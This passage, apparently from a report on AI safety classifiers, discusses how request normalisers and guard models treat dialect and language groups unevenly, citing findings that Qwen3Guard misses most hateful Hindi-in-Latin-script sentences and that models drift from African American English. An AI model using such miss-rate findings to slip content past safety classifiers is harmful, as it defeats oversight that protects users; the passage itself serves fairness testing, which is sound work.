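A normaliser could add to these problems by treating dialect as an error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them preferred to continue text in standard American English even when the user was writing in African American English. A language model that rewrites requests before classification might therefore change a dialect speaker's words more often than other people's, and each change could alter the meaning.

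A classifier can have a low false-positive rate for a group and still serve that group badly. Sabadin and colleagues ran the larger version of Qwen3Guard on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and on hateful sentences without slurs or other obvious words. It flagged 26.2% of the harmless English sentences but only 19.9% of those in Hindi written in Latin letters, the lowest rate of the 11 languages. It also missed 77.1% of the hateful Hindi sentences, compared with 8.6% in English. Hindi speakers had fewer false alarms because the classifier could interpret so little of what they wrote. Qwen3Guard screens requests to assistants and wasn't designed to moderate hate speech, but the result shows why testers need both the false-positive rate and the miss rate for each group.

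No published test appears to measure whether a normaliser makes these differences between groups larger or smaller. A builder can check by running each group's texts through the classifier with and without the normaliser, then comparing how much false alarms and missed harmful requests change for each group.
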